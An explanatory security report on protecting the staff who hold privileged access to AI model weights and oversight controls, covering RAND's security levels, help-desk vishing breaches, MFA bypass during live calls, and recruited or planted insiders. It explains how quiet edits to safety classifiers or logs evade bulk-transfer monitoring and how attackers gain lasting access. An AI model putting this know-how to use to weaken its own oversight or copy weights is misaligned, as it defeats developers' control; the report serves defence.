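# Protecting the people who hold privileged access to AI model weights and oversight controls

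## Who holds privileged access at an AI developer and how attackers reach them

Companies that build advanced AI models restrict who can copy a model and who can change the systems that supervise it. Some staff need these powers to train the model, run the servers, restore lost accounts or adjust the safety filters. Security specialists call such permissions, which ordinary staff lack, privileged access. An outsider who wants a model can attack the software around it, deceive, bribe or threaten someone with privileged access, or get hired alongside them. Anyone with authorised access who does harm counts as an insider, even if the harm is unintentional.

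### Weights and oversight controls

Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model. In its study of weight security, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) to run a finished model. Those prices are old, but stealing the weights still avoids the high cost of training.

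Theft also removes the developer's protections, as Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, explained in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. The developer can't monitor requests to a model that the thief runs on other machines, and further training can undo the refusals that the developer trained in. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that the thief could then redistribute the unrestricted version at scale.

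Oversight controls are the systems that monitor or restrict a model and its users. They include safety classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), activity logs, alerts, the release gates a model must pass before launch, and shutdown controls. Someone can quietly change one of these without taking anything, and the developer will go on relying on a filter that now lets certain requests through or a log that omits one account.

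*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists exfiltration of weights and sabotage of a company's own AI research as separate outcomes. Exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data from a protected system, puts the stolen copy permanently beyond the developer's control, though the developer's own copy works as before. Sabotage, as the paper uses the term, covers poisoned training data and corrupted evaluations as well as tampering with oversight controls. The paper's warning that small changes can compound over time, and that staff may struggle to detect them, also applies to oversight controls. Restoring an altered filter might take minutes once somebody notices the change, but the damage depends on how long it goes unnoticed. RAND's study deals only with theft and leaves the integrity of models out of scope, so its recommendations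 only partly cover sabotage.

### The roles that matter

Job titles vary from company to company. The permissions fall roughly as follows.

| Role | What the role can typically do | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and training engineers | Run and fine-tune models, sometimes read the weights, use versions without safety filters | The shortest path to the weights |
| Infrastructure administrators | Manage servers, storage, encryption keys and deployment software | Power to grant access as well as use it |
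| Identity and help-desk staff | Reset passwords, enrol new login devices, unlock accounts | The identity of almost any employee |
| Security analysts | Read logs, tune and close alerts, investigate colleagues | Knowledge of what the company watches, and a way to hide from it |
| Staff who run safeguards | Change classifiers, usage limits and release gates | Weaker oversight, with no need to touch the weights |
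| Cloud and data-centre staff | Handle or administer the machines that hold the weights | Access under another employer's hiring rules |
| Contractors and suppliers | Depends on the contract: code, support tools, alert handling | A foothold in a less guarded organisation |
| Legal and compliance staff | Use emergency or disclosure access to sensitive records | A route around the normal checks |
| Executives | Approve exceptions, partnerships and outside access | Authority that colleagues hesitate to question |

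Delaney and colleagues want developers to count the people at each tier of access: those who can only query a model, those who can fine-tune it, and those who can reach the weights, including the weights of retired but still capable models. They would also count the people who can use versions with reduced safety filters. This inventory is sensible but omits help desk staff, who may belong to none of these tiers and still be able to give a stranger access to the account of someone in the highest one.

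RAND's interviewees also described "break glass" access, which skips normal approval in an emergency or for legal reasons. The people who hold it are easy to overlook because they may work in operations engineering, legal departments or law enforcement. This access can include every relevant encryption key, and some of its holders have little technical background. Attackers can also get in through suppliers. Those who stole customer data from the retailer Target came in through the firm that serviced its heating and air conditioning.

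### Five kinds of insider

Three defences help to some degree, whatever the insider's motive. Least privilege limits each person to the access a task needs, for only as long as it is needed. Access that expires automatically is called "just-in-time", while "standing" access stays in force whether or not anyone uses it. Multi-party approval requires at least two authorised people to agree before a sensitive action can go ahead. Anomaly monitoring compares recorded activity with what is usual for that person or role, and someone investigates any departures.

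Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris an argument for the first of these. Suppose 50 employees can each read the full weights, and the chief executive is 98% sure that any given one of them won't leak. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. With ten such employees, it falls to 18%. To get it below 5% with all 50, the executive would have to be about 99.9% sure of each. The 98% figure is hypothetical, nobody has measured it, and colleagues' choices are probably not independent. Still, the calculation shows how quickly small doubts about individuals add up as more people get access.

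Beyond these general measures, the right defence depends on what the insider knows and wants.

Attackers can deceive an insider by inventing an identity or a situation, which is called pretexting. Deception by voice call, usually to get a credential or an account reset, is called vishing. Because a deceived insider means well, vetting does nothing against these attacks and penalties do little. Making sure the person has nothing to give away helps far more. Phishing-resistant authentication does this for logins by using a cryptographic key that works only on the genuine site, so the user has no code to read out. Account recovery, the procedure that issues new credentials when someone loses the old ones, needs rules that staff cannot waive, however persuasive the caller is.

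Recruited insiders know they are helping someone, but often do not know who. RAND stresses that an adversary can pose as anyone and tailor the story to the employee's convictions, such as a belief that the company should be more open or that AI should advance more slowly. Appeals to loyalty may then have no effect. A second approver and good monitoring matter more, and so does a manager who learns about grievances before a recruiter can exploit them.

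Recruitment can turn into coercion. In one method RAND describes, the recruiter asks for a small improper favour, then threatens to expose it. Other recruiters threaten the employee or their family directly. The threat of dismissal does little to deter someone under that pressure. They need a way to tell their employer early and in confidence, and protection afterwards. Delaney and colleagues therefore ask developers to report whether staff who think they are being targeted have a confidential way to raise it.

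A planted insider took the job to do harm. Checks before hiring address this most directly, but RAND warns that a state can train candidates long before it picks a company, because many employers select on similar criteria. A clean record is therefore limited evidence, and developers also have to limit what new staff can access. A self-motivated insider acts alone out of anger, belief or greed. There is no handler or other outside contact for investigators to find, so detection depends on noticing what the person does inside the systems, and prevention depends on withdrawing access promptly when people change jobs or leave.

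### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

RAND's study lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories that range from software flaws to armed break-ins. One category, human intelligence, covers bribes and cooperation, extortion, candidate placement, pressure on the organisation through investors or business partners, and access that the organisation's leaders agree to give. The study puts deception of staff in a different category, compromise of existing credentials, so a company that reads only the human-intelligence entries will miss attacks that deceive help-desk staff.

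The study then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker that each should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some staff-related measures RAND adds at that level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Least privilege, multifactor login, access logs, basic training |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Hardware security keys, logs of all sensitive interactions, staff drills |
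| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Multi-party approval, automated anomaly detection, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | A stronger insider programme, occasional integrity tests, hardware protection for logs |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone, personal protection for people who handle sensitive material |

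RAND's threat model includes insiders only from SL3 upward. RAND notes that they are one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2, so a company can fully meet the SL2 benchmark and remain exposed to its own staff. No one could reach SL5 when RAND's study appeared. Anthropic put sophisticated insiders outside the scope of its security standard in a February 2026 risk report, which Delaney and colleagues quote.

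RAND set the levels by judgement, after interviewing 32 experts and collecting estimates of how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker on a scale of 1 to 5. It generally placed a countermeasure at the lowest level where the attack scored above 1. Nobody has tested whether companies at SL3 lose fewer secrets than companies at SL2. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Their views on human-intelligence attacks varied widely, although they agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Some insisted that the number of people with access to the weights be cut to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests easing this dispute by giving staff an interface through which they can use the weights but cannot easily copy them.

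### The public record on stolen weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both findings can be true if theft means taking weights out of a developer's protected systems, because someone who received a copy legitimately can also leak it.

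The nearest candidate since then is Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that a financially motivated criminal group stole account data and access credentials in an attack the company discovered on 6 October 2026. Later that month, intruders entered through a third-party cloud provider, reached development machines and obtained datasets and "other AI-related data". In the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險*, 林 (2026) writes that the company admitted, in an updated notice, access to incomplete model weights belonging to some customers, and that the remedies included removing unnecessary privileges. Neither account identifies the models, and at least one customer used Fireworks to run open-weight models, whose weights are already public.

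The 2025 finding needs qualifying as of December 2026, but probably not reversing. A single news report suggests that partial weights may have been within reach of criminals at a hosting company, but there is still no confirmed public case of anyone stealing the complete weights of a leading developer's closed model. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. The lack of a confirmed public case is therefore weak evidence about the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to defend against.

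Distillation, in which a competitor sends a model large numbers of queries and trains its own model on the answers, is a separate problem. It can let the competitor imitate the model's abilities without the weights or an insider's help. In September 2026, American security agencies warned that six China-based firms had done this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Privileged access can still make distillation easier, because, as RAND points out, an attacker with an employee's credentials might reset the counters that cap a customer's use.

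### One attack, step by step

Take an invented case. An attacker wants the weights of an unreleased model and knows the name of an engineer who works on it.

The attacker calls the help desk, claims to be the engineer and asks for an account reset. The attack is easiest to stop at this point. A recovery rule can require the help desk agent to call back on a number already on file, or require a manager who knows the engineer to confirm the request. Better still, the help desk software can block the reset of a privileged account until a second person approves it, so the agent doesn't have to judge whether the caller sounds genuine.

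If the help desk approves the reset, the attacker can log in. Phishing-resistant authentication prevents the real engineer from giving away a code, but it doesn't help if the help desk has enrolled a new key for the attacker. Allowing only company-managed computers to connect could still block the login. The real engineer may also notice that the old credentials no longer work and report it, though a reset made overnight may go unnoticed until morning.

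Suppose an attacker controls an engineer's account and uses it to request temporary access to the weights. If the engineer had standing access, the attacker could reach the weights without a request. Just-in-time access requires the attacker to state a purpose, and least privilege may rule out the request if the engineer's current work does not call for it. Under multi-party approval, a second person must also approve the request. That person sees a plausible request under a familiar name, and will stop the attack only if they contact the engineer through another channel or know the project well enough to find the request odd.

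Once somebody approves, the account can read the weights, and the defender has to detect the copying before it finishes. An interface that lets people use the weights but not copy them may prevent the theft. Anomaly monitoring should detect a new device and an unusual volume of data, and the size of the weights slows the copying. Two terabytes take about four and a half hours to transfer at one gigabit per second, and more than 18 days at ten megabits per second. Limiting the output rate therefore gives the monitoring team more time, although RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits work and how much they hinder legitimate users.

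If the engineer is a recruited insider, the attacker can skip the first two steps. The engineer's identity is genuine and passes every check, so only the limits on access, the second approver and the monitoring remain to stop the attack. If the target is an activity log or a safety classifier, the last step also changes. The attacker may need to edit only a few lines, which a monitor for bulk transfers will not detect.

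## Breaches that began with a phone call or a false identity

Several large companies have lost control of important systems because somebody believed an impostor. In the best-documented cases, the attackers sought powers that AI developers also give to staff and contractors, such as resetting a login, enrolling a new device or changing other people's accounts, though the victims were not AI developers themselves. The quality of the evidence varies. A regulator investigated the Twitter case, while the Clorox account comes from the company's lawsuit and the Marks and Spencer account from its chairman. Much of the detail about the 2026 campaign comes from companies that sell defences against it.

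### Twitter, July 2020

On the afternoon of 14 July 2020, one or more hackers began calling Twitter employees and claiming to be from the company's IT help desk, according to the New York Department of Financial Services investigation quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *NYDFS Issues Report on Twitter Hack*. The callers said they were dealing with a fault in the VPN, the encrypted connection that staff at home use to reach a company's systems. SC Media's *Twitter hackers lured employees to give up VPN credentials* explains that employees had good reason to believe this, because everyone was using the VPN and it often failed. The callers also seem to have looked up employees' titles and functions beforehand.

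The Twitter hackers, led by a 17-year-old, sent employees to a website that looked identical to the real VPN login page. Four employees gave up their credentials, according to FX News Group's *Investigation into Twitter hack targeting crypto firms*. The hackers then reached Twitter's internal administrative tools and hijacked the accounts of Barack Obama, Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and several cryptocurrency companies, among others. CyberScoop puts the total at more than 100 prominent accounts. The hackers swindled Twitter users out of more than $118,000 in bitcoin, TechTarget's *Twitter hackers posed as IT staff, used VPN issues as a lure* reports.

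The department criticised gaps in Twitter's security leadership and its handling of the move to remote work. The calls might have failed if employees had hung up and rung the help desk themselves, or if the VPN had required phishing-resistant authentication.

Of these cases, Twitter's is the closest to an attack on oversight controls. The hackers gained the powers of the staff who ran the platform and used them on other people's accounts, without needing to copy anything. The $118,000 they made from one bitcoin scam is a poor guide to the harm the same access could have done.

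### Clorox, August 2023

In the breach at Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, the caller asked for help instead of offering it. Cognizant, an IT services company, ran Clorox's service desk from 2013 to 2023, according to *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* (Today's General Counsel, 2025). Cognizant's agents could reset passwords and multifactor authentication (MFA), the second proof of identity required at login, usually a code or an approval on the employee's phone.

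Clorox alleges that in August 2023 a criminal called its vendor's service desk, posed as an employee and asked for new credentials. According to the complaint, as described in *After $380M hack, Clorox sues its “service desk” vendor* (Anderson, 2025), the caller obtained a new password and resets of two separate MFA systems, logged in, and looked for a more trusted user. The intruder found one in IT security, then called the desk again, posing as that person.

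The second call matters most to a company that restricts privileged access. The first account needed no special permissions, because the intruder could use it to find out who had them, and the same desk handled those people's resets.

Clorox required agents to verify callers through an internal system, MyID, and to notify the relevant people after any reset. The complaint includes three partial transcripts that allegedly show agents resetting passwords without asking even for an employee number or a manager's name, according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025). Prompt notice after the first reset could have raised the alarm before the second call.

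Six months before the attack, Clorox had asked for an updated procedure. According to a passage of the complaint that CISO2CISO reproduces, Cognizant's service desk lead replied that the work was complete: "Educated the team." Clorox alleges that this was a lie. Even if the reply was true, an assurance about training is weak evidence of what agents do on the phone.

Clorox is seeking $380 million, by its own calculation, plus punitive damages, according to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025). Cognizant denies responsibility. It says Clorox hired it for a narrow range of help desk work, which it performed reasonably. In a statement that Cyber Daily printed, it called Clorox's own security "inept". Both companies could be partly right, since a help desk can let an intruder in and weak defences inside the network can then make the damage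 far worse. The transcripts are the strongest evidence in the complaint, but they are incomplete and Clorox chose them.

### Marks and Spencer, April 2025

Attackers breached the British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) on 17 April 2025 through what its chairman, Archie Norman, called "sophisticated impersonation". He told MPs on 8 July that they had posed as a particular person, had that person's details, and got in partly through a third party (House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). Claims Journal's *M&S Says April Cyberattack Caused by Third-Party Impersonation* (2025) adds that they impersonated one of the retailer's third-party users, which suggests someone outside the company with access to its systems.

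Norman did not say whom the attackers approached, whether they telephoned, or which check failed, but he insisted that they had done more than turn up and ask for a new password. A help-desk reset is still a reasonable guess. Norman believed that the hacking group Scattered Spider had instigated the attack, according to TheIndustry.fashion's *M&S cyber attackers may have worked with Asia-based DragonForce, MPs hear* (2025). *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, describes how an overlapping group posed as employees and asked help desks for password resets and changes to multi-factor authentication. That description fits M&S but does not name the company.

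M&S discovered the intruders on 19 April and shut down many of its systems to contain them. It took no online orders for more than six weeks. Norman's estimate of £300 million was for lost profit before insurance and other recoveries, which the company hoped would cover as much as half.

In the two or three years before the breach, M&S had tripled its security staff to 80 and doubled its security spending. Norman blamed old systems that were hard to separate from one another and the number of people using them. About 50,000 people, including contractors, work on M&S's systems, and an attacker needs to succeed with only one of them. Far fewer people have access to an AI developer's weights, but the Clorox intruder reportedly started with an ordinary account, so the relevant group is everyone whose login a help desk can reset.

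Early in its recovery, M&S stopped all remote work on its systems and required the people rebuilding them to work inside a protected data centre. Norman acknowledged that this was slower than using outside contractors around the world.

### The single sign-on campaign of 2026

In January 2026, callers were again phoning employees and posing as IT staff, on a much larger scale than before. They wanted access to single sign-on accounts, which open many of a company's applications with one login. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Mandiant had linked the activity to several groups whose methods matched those of ShinyHunters, a criminal extortion brand. One group told employees that their company was updating its MFA settings, according to ITPro's *Google issues warning over ShinyHunters-branded vishing campaigns*.

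The most detailed account is of another group, which called itself BlackFile. Larsen, McLellan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Welcome to BlackFile* that it targeted dozens of organisations in North America, Australia and Britain. Its hired callers often rang employees on their personal mobiles, away from the company's security tools and normal support channels. They said that a change of login method was compulsory, which gave the employee an innocent explanation for any security alert that followed.

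The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026), a government agency, warned in May that callers had persuaded help desk staff to reset MFA or enrol attackers' devices. The agency attributes these incidents to failures of identity procedures, not software flaws, and advises companies to require stronger verification and approval for every reset.

One stolen login gave the intruders access to email, shared documents and customer records. In one case that Larsen and colleagues investigated, a script downloaded more than a million files. The intruders used the applications' own export functions and seldom needed malware, so security software on staff laptops had little to detect. BlackFile typically demanded millions of dollars but often lowered its demand to the low six figures when a victim negotiated. Larsen and colleagues give no total for the losses. The group announced in May that it was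 closing "under this name", and Larsen and colleagues suspect it will return under another.

### Why codes and push approvals fail during a live call

Most of the targeted companies presumably used multi-factor authentication, since the callers had tools built to get past it. Researchers at Okta, which sells login systems, took several of these tools apart, and Okta's *Phishing kits adapt to the script of callers* (2026) explains how the tools work.

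The employee types a password into the false page, and the attacker enters it on the genuine one. The genuine site then requires a second proof of identity. The attacker sees which kind is needed, changes the false page to match and tells the employee what to do. Each common kind of proof fails for a slightly different reason.

The genuine site accepts a correct one-time code from anyone who enters it before it expires, whether that is the employee or a stranger. An attacker who collects codes by email may read them too late, but one who phones the employee gets them within seconds.

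A push approval sends a request to the employee's phone, which the employee can accept or refuse. It relies on an employee who isn't logging in being surprised by the request, and they should then refuse it. The caller gets around this by telling the employee beforehand that a request is coming.

The industry introduced number matching to prevent employees from carelessly approving login prompts. The login page displays a number, and the employee has to pick or enter the same one on their phone. But an attacker who calls the employee has the genuine page open and can read the number out to them.

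All three rely on the employee to notice that the website is false while a confident caller explains why it looks unfamiliar. Phishing-resistant authentication does not depend on that. Okta has a commercial interest in recommending it, but Larsen and colleagues and the Canadian agency also recommend it.

### How one mistake becomes lasting access

A relayed code gives the attacker a single session. The company may end that session after some hours, and the attacker would then have to call again for a new code. BlackFile avoided this by going straight to the account's security settings and registering its own MFA device. Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) describes the same step in the wider campaign.

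Once the attacker's device is enrolled on the employee's account, the attacker can answer the login system's challenges without the employee. The call may have taken only a few minutes, but the access lasts until someone finds and removes the device. Resetting the password may not be enough, because the device stays enrolled and may help the attacker recover the account. Responders have to check every enrolled device and end every open session.

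Companies also have to check connected applications. According to Mandiant, in the first half of 2025 another group phoned employees and persuaded them to authorise a doctored version of a legitimate business application. That authorisation let the application access the company's data.

Attackers can get around phishing-resistant login by enrolling a key of their own. Okta's *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* examines a tool that callers probably use to get employees to approve a new passkey (a cryptographic login key) that belongs to the attacker. The attacker can then log in as the employee. So a company that issues security keys to its engineers also has to control who can add another key, and by what procedure.

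The danger to an AI developer depends mostly on how long an attacker can keep access. An attacker who stays in an engineer's account can read the project's messages, learn who approves requests for access to the weights, and wait for a week when such a request would look normal. No public case documents this, but the Clorox complaint describes a simpler version, in which the intruder used one account to choose the next. Mandiant found that the group that overlaps with Scattered Spider also explored victims' privileged access management systems, which companies use to issue and control administrators' access.

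### What the callers had in common

Descriptions of such attacks usually attribute their success to authority, urgency, inside knowledge and the helpfulness of support staff. The recorded breaches support some of these explanations better than others.

| | Twitter | Clorox (as alleged) | M&S | 2026 campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Posed as the IT department | Second call in the name of an IT security employee | Not public | Posed as IT staff, identity providers or vendors |
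| Urgency | A VPN fault | An employee who could not log in | Not public | A compulsory or urgent login change |
| Inside knowledge | Job titles and functions | Little sign of it in the first call | A real person's details | Names, applications in use, support phone numbers |
| Who played the helper | The attacker | The help desk agent | Not public | The attacker in some calls, support staff in others |

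Every case whose details are public involved help with access. A help desk agent who refuses a genuine employee leaves a colleague unable to work and may get a complaint the same day, whereas an agent who helps an impostor notices nothing, and the harm falls later on somebody else. Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* notes that staff can learn to inspect a suspicious email, which waits in the inbox, but a live caller adapts to every objection. It concludes that these calls need business rules suited to each team, because it is hard to train support staff to be unhelpful only to impostors.

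Callers' use of pressure is less well documented than the usual account implies. Clorox says in its complaint that the hacker used no "elaborate ploy" and simply asked. Staff who have learned to be wary of pushy callers could easily fail to suspect a polite one.

Asking the Clorox caller for an employee number or a manager's name would have been better than nothing, but attackers collect this kind of detail, and the M&S attackers had it. Many AI researchers publish under their own names, with their employer and co-authors listed, so an attacker can learn a lot about them before calling. Calling back on the number on file does not rely on what the caller knows.

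### How often breaches start this way

Mandiant's figures for 2025 draw on more than 500,000 hours of investigations and cover only cases in which investigators could work out how the attacker got in. Mandiant calls vishing "voice phishing".

| Way in | All cases | Cases involving cloud systems |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | 32% | 6% |
| Voice phishing | 11% | 23% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | 16% |
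| Email phishing | 6% | 15% |
| Insiders | 6% | 14% |
| Compromise of a third party | 5% | 17% |

Voice phishing ranked second overall and first in the cloud cases. The cloud figures are probably more relevant to developers who train and store models on cloud systems, although the voice phishing campaigns that Mandiant describes there took business data. Voice phishing accounted for 14% of cases in the Americas but was not among the top three categories in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where the third-ranked category accounted for 9%.

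Email phishing fell from 22% of Mandiant's cases in 2022 to 6% in 2025. Relabelling may explain some of that fall, because Google's analysts refined the categories to separate live conversations from messages that rely on the recipient clicking.

Verizon's report covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Among breaches not caused by error or misuse, 31% began with a software flaw, 16% with phishing and 6% with pretexting, which includes invented stories told by email or text message as well as by phone. The pretexting share had barely changed from the year before, so Verizon's data do not show the surge that Mandiant saw.

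The two reports describe different sets of victims. Mandiant counts its own investigations, so a few large campaigns among its clients can shift the percentages. According to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), the company combines cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms and insurance brokers. The mix of cases changes as contributors join or leave.

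Other counts differ again. IBM studied 602 organisations breached up to February 2026. It attributed 17% of attacks to voice and text-message phishing, at an average cost of $5.29 million, and 13% to social engineering such as help-desk impersonation, at an average cost of $5.23 million, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. Help Net Security's *Phishing reclaims the top initial access spot, attackers experiment with AI tools* (2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2026, phishing was the entry point in over a third of the cases where Cisco's security team Talos identified one. These sources show that attackers regularly use deception to get into companies, but they do not support a precise figure for voice phishing.

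Counts of breaches cannot show how often a call succeeds, because they leave out failed attempts. Suppose that 110 of 1,000 breaches began with a call. If attackers had made 1,000 calls, about one in nine would have worked. If they had made 100,000, about one in 900 would have. Calls would account for 11% of breaches in both cases, but a help desk manager would draw very different conclusions about the staff.

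Many successful attacks are missing from the public record as well. Norman told MPs he had been advised that two other large British companies had suffered major attacks in the previous four months and not reported them. Victims also discover some intrusions only because the criminals demand money. Ransom notes and threats from attackers first revealed 17% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in the Americas in 2025. Mandiant also found attackers targeting companies that develop AI, but it gives no separate figures for those companies. Someone who used a phone call to copy model weights for a government would have no reason to send a ransom note.

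## Insiders who were recruited, planted or acted for themselves

The employees at Twitter and elsewhere who were deceived by callers thought they were helping a colleague. Other insiders know that they are breaking their employer's rules. Court records and company statements describe enough of these people to allow a comparison, but some are stronger evidence than others. A civil complaint gives one party's version of events. Criminal charges require only probable cause, which is far less than proof. A guilty plea is an admission, and a conviction at trial means that prosecutors convinced a jury beyond reasonable doubt. Company statements tend to be the earliest and least complete accounts.

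### How a recruiter opens

In July 2025 a stranger calling himself "Syndicate" messaged Joe Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, on Signal. Tidy later reported that the stranger offered him 15% of any ransom for access to his work computer, then raised the offer to 25%. The stranger claimed to represent Medusa, a criminal group that supplies ransomware to other criminals, and said insiders had already helped it attack a British healthcare company and an American emergency-services provider. He offered a deposit of half a bitcoin, then worth about $55,000, to show good faith.

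Tidy told his editors and kept the conversation going. When he stalled, his phone was flooded with login requests, any of which he might have accepted by accident. The BBC disconnected him from its systems as a precaution.

Unlike the recruiters RAND describes, this one did not tailor his story to his target. He named a price in his opening messages, and he seems to have overestimated how much access a reporter had. This approach takes little effort, so a criminal group can send hundreds of such messages and wait for one reply. He was trying to recruit Tidy when he boasted about earlier insiders, so those claims may be false. The move from persuasion to a technical attack is better evidence, because Tidy saw it happen. It also gives employers a practical reason to want early reports of bribe offers, since someone who has just refused one may soon face an attack on their account.

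### Paid to share a screen

Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, used support agents outside the United States, some of them employed by contractors. The agents could see customers' names, addresses, identity documents and account histories so that they could answer questions, but they could not see passwords or move money. In May 2025 Coinbase told the US securities regulator that criminals had paid several agents to copy customer records. The criminals wanted to use the records to contact customers while posing as Coinbase.

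Coinbase's monitoring had already detected agents opening records without a business reason, and the company had dismissed those agents. It informed the public only after the criminals demanded $20 million on 11 May. It refused to pay, offered the same sum as a reward for information, and estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million. In its notice to the attorney general of Maine, Coinbase said the breach affected 69,461 people and began on 26 December 2024, about four and a half months before the demand.

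Reuters reported that staff at TaskUs, a contractor in India, discovered at least one part of the Coinbase breach when they caught an employee photographing her work screen with her own phone. Customers who sued allege that the criminals paid $200 a picture. In December 2025 Coinbase's chief executive announced that police in Hyderabad had arrested a former support agent.

A similar case at CrowdStrike, an American security company, became public in November 2025, when a criminal group posted pictures of the company's internal screens on Telegram. CrowdStrike said that it had dismissed an employee the month before for sharing pictures of his computer screen, that nobody had breached its systems, and that it had passed the case to the police. The criminals told the news site BleepingComputer that they had agreed to pay him $25,000 for access to the network. They also said he had sent them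 login cookies (small files that keep a user signed in), but that CrowdStrike had cut off his access by then. The claims about the payment and the cookies come only from the criminals, who have a reputation to promote. Neither side has explained who approached whom, or how long the arrangement lasted.

An employee could use a phone to photograph a screen showing the settings of a safety classifier, a list of monitoring rules or the names of the people who approve access. No control on copying files would prevent this, and the developer's file-transfer logs would not record it. Model weights, which run to terabytes, are too large to steal this way.

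### The manager who investigated his own leak

Peter Williams had far more access than a support agent. He was an Australian who had reportedly worked for his country's signals intelligence agency before becoming general manager of Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant finds software flaws and builds tools to exploit them for the United States and its allies. Court documents describe Williams as a "super-user" of the secure network that held this work.

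In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets. Over about three years he had taken at least eight components of the company's hacking tools, carried them out on a portable drive and sold them to a Russian broker that openly advertises the Russian government as a customer. The contracts, which he signed under a false name, provided an initial payment for each component and further payments for support. The broker promised him millions of dollars and paid about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency. Prosecutors put the company's loss at $35 million. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

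Nothing published suggests that a handler cultivated Williams. He seems to have picked the buyer himself, because of the price it offered. His rank helped him avoid detection. When Trenchant learned in October 2024 that one of its components had reached an unauthorised broker, it put him in charge of the internal investigation. According to prosecutors, he stood by while the company in effect blamed another employee for what he had done, and he kept selling while the FBI was interviewing him about the leak. He confessed in August 2025, when agents confronted him with their evidence.

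Williams had passed the checks that governments and defence contractors apply, was well paid and held one of the most trusted positions in the company. Few AI developers screen their staff that closely. The weak point in his case was the investigation. A company with perhaps a dozen people who can understand a leak of weights will be tempted to ask one of them to investigate, but it should use somebody from outside the group.

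### Hired under a false name

American officials estimate that North Korea has placed thousands of IT workers in foreign companies under stolen or invented identities. Most of them do the job and send the wages home. They depend on helpers in the country where they claim to live, who receive the company laptops and keep them running so that the workers can control them from abroad.

The best-documented helper is Christina Chapman of Arizona, who pleaded guilty in February 2025 and was sentenced to 102 months in prison. Over three years she helped North Korean workers get jobs at 309 American companies, using the identities of 68 real people. The employers included a Silicon Valley technology company and an aerospace manufacturer. The scheme brought in more than $17 million, and investigators found over 90 laptops at her home. The investigation of Chapman exposed the scheme, and many of the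 employers presumably learned from it who they had been paying.

KnowBe4, an American firm that trains other companies' staff to recognise deception, caught its impostor much sooner. In July 2024 it hired a software engineer for its internal AI team who had passed four video interviews and a background check using a stolen American identity and a doctored photograph. According to KnowBe4, the new laptop began to load malicious software soon after it arrived. Security software raised an alert at 9.55 pm, and the security team had isolated the machine by about 10.20. The company said it lost no data, partly because new employees start with very limited access.

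Some of these workers take data as well as wages. In June 2025, American prosecutors announced charges over a scheme in which a worker abroad allegedly opened files containing export-controlled technical data at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

No AI developer has publicly identified a planted employee, but Anthropic has disclosed attempts. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a filing with the US securities regulator before its stock-market listing, described past and expected targeting by "individuals seeking employment under false identities". Anthropic also warned that states and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. Such warnings are usually weak evidence, because securities law encourages companies to list every risk they can think of. The warning about false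 identities is a little stronger, because Anthropic wrote that the targeting had already happened. It did not say how many applicants there were, whether any were hired, or whom they worked for. Some may not have been planted, since people also use false identities to get well-paid remote jobs.

### Engineers with a new job in view

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 and wrote software for the data centres where the company trains its AI models. The job gave him legitimate access to the designs of Google's chips and of the systems that link them. In March 2024 a grand jury indicted him on four counts of stealing trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The department alleged that he moved confidential files to a personal account while secretly affiliated with AI companies in China. Prosecutors later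 added charges of economic espionage, which require an intent to benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of espionage and seven of theft.

According to the indictment, from May 2022 he pasted material from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which kept Google's system for detecting data transfers from raising an immediate alarm. A few weeks after he began, the head of a Chinese start-up offered him the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. In 2023 he founded his own company. He did not tell Google about the offer or the company. While he was in China that December, a colleague scanned his badge for him at a Google building so that he appeared to be at work.

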